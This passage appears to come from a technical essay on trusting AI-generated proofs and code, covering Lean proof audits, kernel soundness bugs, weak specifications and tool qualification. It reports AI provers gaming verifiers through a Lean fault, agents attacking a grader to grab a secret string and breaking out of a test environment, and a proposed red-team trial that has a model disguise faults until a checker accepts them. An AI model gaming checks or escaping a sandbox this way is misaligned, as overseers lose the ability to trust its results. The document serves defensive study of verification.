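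With a perfect checker, m would be zero and none of this would matter. Kang and Kim (2026) make this argument precise in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. They show that any proof a sound checker accepts is correct, whatever program proposed it, and that a better proposer only changes which candidates arrive first. This is the strongest support for trusting output from an AI system that nobody understands. But they also point out that a checker's soundness is a claim about every possible input, so no list of passed tests can establish it.

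### Theorems accepted without a proof

The best measurements of such gaps come from mathematics, where researchers train and test models with Lean. Lean is a proof assistant like Coq, which was used for CompCert's proof. Users can leave a hole in a Lean proof and fill it later. Lean treats the hole as an unproved assumption and normally prints a warning. In older versions, a fault in the software around the proof-checking kernel sometimes suppressed the warning, and some evaluation programs then counted the theorem as proved.

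Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, traced at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this fault. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often proofs rely on it by running three proof-writing models on four benchmarks and listing the assumptions behind every accepted proof. On PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems, many of the accepted proofs from the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on the fault.

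| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Left after the audit | Share unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

With 128 independent attempts, the model failed on 649 problems and the evaluation missed eight of those failures, so m was only about 1.2 percent. But the model solved only ten problems, so almost half of the accepted proofs were incomplete. Going from 32 to 128 attempts added one complete proof and four incomplete ones to those accepted, which is consistent with the arithmetic of impossible tasks. These are single runs with small counts, so the exact proportions may not replicate.

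Tree search searches directly for acceptance, because it uses acceptance by Lean as a score to steer later attempts. It produced more unproved results than independent attempts did, but also more real ones. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the unproved results to the search, and suggest that it makes a model do more of what it already tends to do. The other two models produced no unproved results on any benchmark. On a 200-problem physics benchmark, DeepSeek's model produced the suspicious pattern on one problem, but Lean rejected those attempts.

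### Empty specifications and attacks on the grader

A model can also pass because the specification is too weak. For this reason, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that acceptance by a verifier is not enough. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and found 398 mechanically confirmed defects, such as false theorems and theorems whose assumptions contradict each other. The count includes copies of the same benchmarks, so it isn't an error rate.

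One of the contradictory theorems assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a sequence. This included zero, which is trivially a period in Lean, so the assumption could never hold and any conclusion followed from it. People had made this mistake, and a prover could benefit from it without any skill at deception. A search for acceptance will find such a theorem because it is the easiest one to prove. Mistakes like this can also make a theorem false, which lowers a model's score because the theorem can't be proved.

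Models have attacked graders outside mathematics as well. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on hacking tasks in an isolated test environment, where an agent showed success by obtaining a secret string. Kang and Kim, citing OpenAI's report, write that most of the agents had already attacked the grader and obtained the string by cheating before some of them broke out and attacked the company Hugging Face. These agents had instructions to break into systems and ran without the usual safeguards, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often a coding assistant would do the same. It does show that a capable system under pressure to score may target the grader itself.

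### Faults inside proof checkers

The incomplete proofs on PutnamBench exploited software around Lean's kernel. The kernel is a much smaller target. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper on a large collaborative proof effort, describes it as Lean's smallest and most trusted component, which checks proofs written in a very simple language. According to the paper, soundness faults are rare but not unheard of. These bugs let someone prove "False", from which every other statement follows.

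They became less rare in the summer of 2026, when people began searching for them with strong models.

| Fixed | How people found it | What other checks did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A researcher working with GPT-5.6 Sol | Lean's recommended tool for untrusted proofs, Comparator, was unaffected |
| 28 July | A researcher with AI assistance | Comparator accepted the false proof; an up-to-date second checker, nanoda, did not |
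| 14 September, three faults | OpenAI's internal models, in deliberate testing | nanoda caught one and accepted another; the last affected only checkers built on Lean's runtime |

The first row comes from the Lean (2026) release notes, and later Lean notes describe the other faults. All of these faults need a specially constructed input, so a mathematician checking their own work would be very unlikely to trigger one by accident. Monniaux and Boulmé made a similar argument about Coq, but this reasoning doesn't cover a generator that searches for such inputs.

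A "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, revealed the July fault. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of a definition. The second checker, nanoda, examined that part, but its previous version had an unrelated bug. In the proof, the part the kernel didn't check contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, so both checkers passed the proof.

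*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay by two practitioners, says that a person knowingly published the Collatz proof as a demonstration. Reviewers, including the language model Claude, could see that the proof was a cheat. According to the essay, it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately searched for all the faults it found or whether some appeared when a model in training exploited them for reward. Lean's release notes attribute the September faults to adversarial testing. The evidence therefore shows that AI systems can help find faults in a proof kernel, but it does not show that an AI system has used such a fault unprompted to get a wrong answer accepted.

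Max and his co-author on the essay have bet 256 dollars on whether an AI-written proof of an important result will pass Comparator within a year and then withstand at least 48 hours of expert scrutiny before somebody finds the flaw. Max bets that it will, arguing that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat and that people will not spot every well-hidden trick.

Thomas, who writes Lean tools, expects more kernel faults but doubts that an exploit would escape experts' notice. He says an exploit usually needs conspicuous constructions, and experts can inspect the same proof in many ways. For example, when the faulty Collatz definition is written as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. He is less confident that experts would notice a wrong specification. His argument also depends on experts taking an interest, and they would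 examine a proof about one company's flap controller only if the company paid for their time.

### Closing known gaps

Banning unproved assumptions is the easiest defence. Lean can list every assumption that a theorem depends on, and this list exposed the incomplete PutnamBench proofs. Comparator automates the check by accepting only a short list of standard assumptions. It also compares the theorem with a trusted copy, because a generator might prove a different theorem or delete the original. Rute (2025) noted in a discussion among Lean users that the message "no errors found" doesn't show that the theorem still exists.

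The audit disqualified 19 of the 44 solutions from the longer tree search, and Lean's developers have since fixed the fault those solutions exploited. A model trained against the stricter check would gain nothing from exploiting such a fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend using the strictest available check in training as well as in the final evaluation.

In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the Meituan LongCat Team (2026) built this into the reward for its model. A small program compares each proof with the original statement, and the reward excludes proofs that alter the theorem or invent assumptions. The resulting model proved 41.5 percent of PutnamBench with at most 220 attempts per problem, so a strict reward is compatible with good performance. Measuring how much cheating the check removes would require training the same model with and without it. The other two models in Vamshi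 and Yang's audit produced no incomplete proofs, which also suggests that training matters, but those models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

Using several checkers helps against undiscovered faults. Lean has a public arena for independently written kernels, where a disagreement between two kernels points to a bug in at least one of them. If two checkers each miss 1 percent of wrong proofs and their misses are independent, only 1 wrong proof in 10,000 gets past both. A generator that tests its proofs against both checkers can search for wrong proofs that both accept, as the Collatz proof shows, but it then has to find two faults instead of one.

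Separate programs can have the same faults. A checker called lean4lean had the same July fault as Lean's kernel because that part of its code was ported from the kernel. One of the September faults also affected nanoda, which a different programmer had written in a different language. DO-330 calls for different teams and technical approaches to prevent faults with a shared cause, and both cases support that advice. A checker's users also need to install updates quickly, which conflicts with aviation's practice of leaving a qualified tool unchanged for years.

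Proving the checker sound is a stronger defence, as Tristan and Leroy showed for compilers. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker that examines proofs about small programs before they run inside the Linux operating system, a modern form of Necula and Lee's packet filters. Its developers proved it sound and then compared it with an older, unproved checker. They randomly altered more than 1,700 valid proof files in ways that respected the file format, and examined cases where only the older checker accepted a step. This exposed five bugs in the older checker, two of which nothing else had found. Three bugs let a malicious file crash it, and the smallest such file was only 180 bytes.

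The proof of Keel doesn't cover everything either. It assumes that a real compiler and real memory behave as the formal description says, so the developers also tested the compiled program. For a flight controller, using the CompCert compiler could justify part of that assumption.

A team can also limit what the generator learns about the final checker. VeCoGen and LPO work well partly because they return error messages and counterexamples to the generator, but each message also reveals something about the checker. The team could let the generator use one checker during development and keep a different one, with its own set of properties, for acceptance. If the second checker often rejects code that the first accepted, the generator has probably been exploiting the first. Once the team sends those rejections back, however, the generator can search for code that passes the second checker too.

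### Independence when one model writes everything

Even a checker with no faults will accept a wrong controller if the specification repeats the controller's mistake. DO-178C's independence rule, under which someone other than the producer verifies an item, addresses this problem for human engineers. Two engineers who read the requirement separately are less likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose a writer misreads a requirement one time in 20. If a second writer's misreadings are unrelated, both go wrong in 1 case out of 400, and even then their mistakes have to match before the code passes. Now suppose that one language model writes the code and the tests in separate sessions, and that when it misreads the requirement once, it repeats the same misreading four times out of five. Matching mistakes then occur in 1 case out of 25, at least 16 times as often. For the filter, the model might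 wrongly decide both times that the limit applies to the stored value. Its code then returns 13.5 degrees one cycle after a long command ends, and its test expects 13.5. (These rates are invented, but the gripper program that passed its own properties failed in this way.)

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found such shared errors in an audit of 161 verified-code problems in Lean. AI systems based on Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi wrote their own specifications and tried to prove them equivalent to the reference specifications. In seven runs, Lean accepted an equivalence proof although the reference was flawed. In three of these runs, the generated specification reproduced the reference's bug, and in two it reused a faulty helper function from the reference. In the other two, both specifications made demands that no program could meet for some input, so the equivalence was vacuous.

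Claude and Kimi reused the same faulty helper. So a team that buys its tests from a second AI supplier doesn't get independent tests if both models start from the same flawed material. The audit's seven runs don't show how often this would happen in control software, where requirements in English leave more room for both shared and differing interpretations.

When AI writes the artifacts, independence therefore depends on three conditions that the DO-178C rule could take for granted between two people. Whoever writes the specification should not see the code, should tend to make different errors from the code's author, and should gain nothing when the code passes. The second condition favours using another model or, better, an engineer. A new session of the same model meets at most the first condition, even though it has no memory of writing the code. For proofs, Rute goes further and asks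 that someone write the reference statement independently of the solution, test it extensively and ideally inspect it by hand.

A contract can be tested without the code. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gives a verifier some example calls with their expected results and makes it ignore the body of the function. The limiter's contract in the VeCoGen example guaranteed only that the output would lie between −15 and 15 when the input was out of range. If an engineer adds the test "an input of 20 must give 15", the verifier can't derive 15 from that contract. The test fails even if the code is right, which shows the engineer that the contract is too weak. But the expected values have to come from somebody other than the generator, or a misreading shared by them and the contract will pass this test too.

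### What qualification has tested

TQL-5 qualification tests use examples written in advance, and DO-330's precautions against shared causes and interference guard against accidents. A generator that submits thousands of variations until one passes satisfies both precautions, because it shares no code with the checker and doesn't interfere with it.

The published accounts from Ansys and MathWorks don't describe a trial against a generator that searches for acceptance, and TQL-4 doesn't require one. It has not been established whether anyone has assessed a checker qualified at today's levels in this way, so the value of m for an AI generator is unknown.

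A team could test its own checker by taking controllers with known faults, instructing a strong model to disguise each fault until the checker accepts the program, and counting the successes and the attempts each one took. Any success would reveal a gap to close. A run with no successes would support the checker only against that model and that number of attempts, so the team would have to repeat the trial whenever a stronger model became available. OpenAI ran a trial of this kind on Lean and found three ways to prove a falsehood in its kernel, which specialists had already patched twice that summer.
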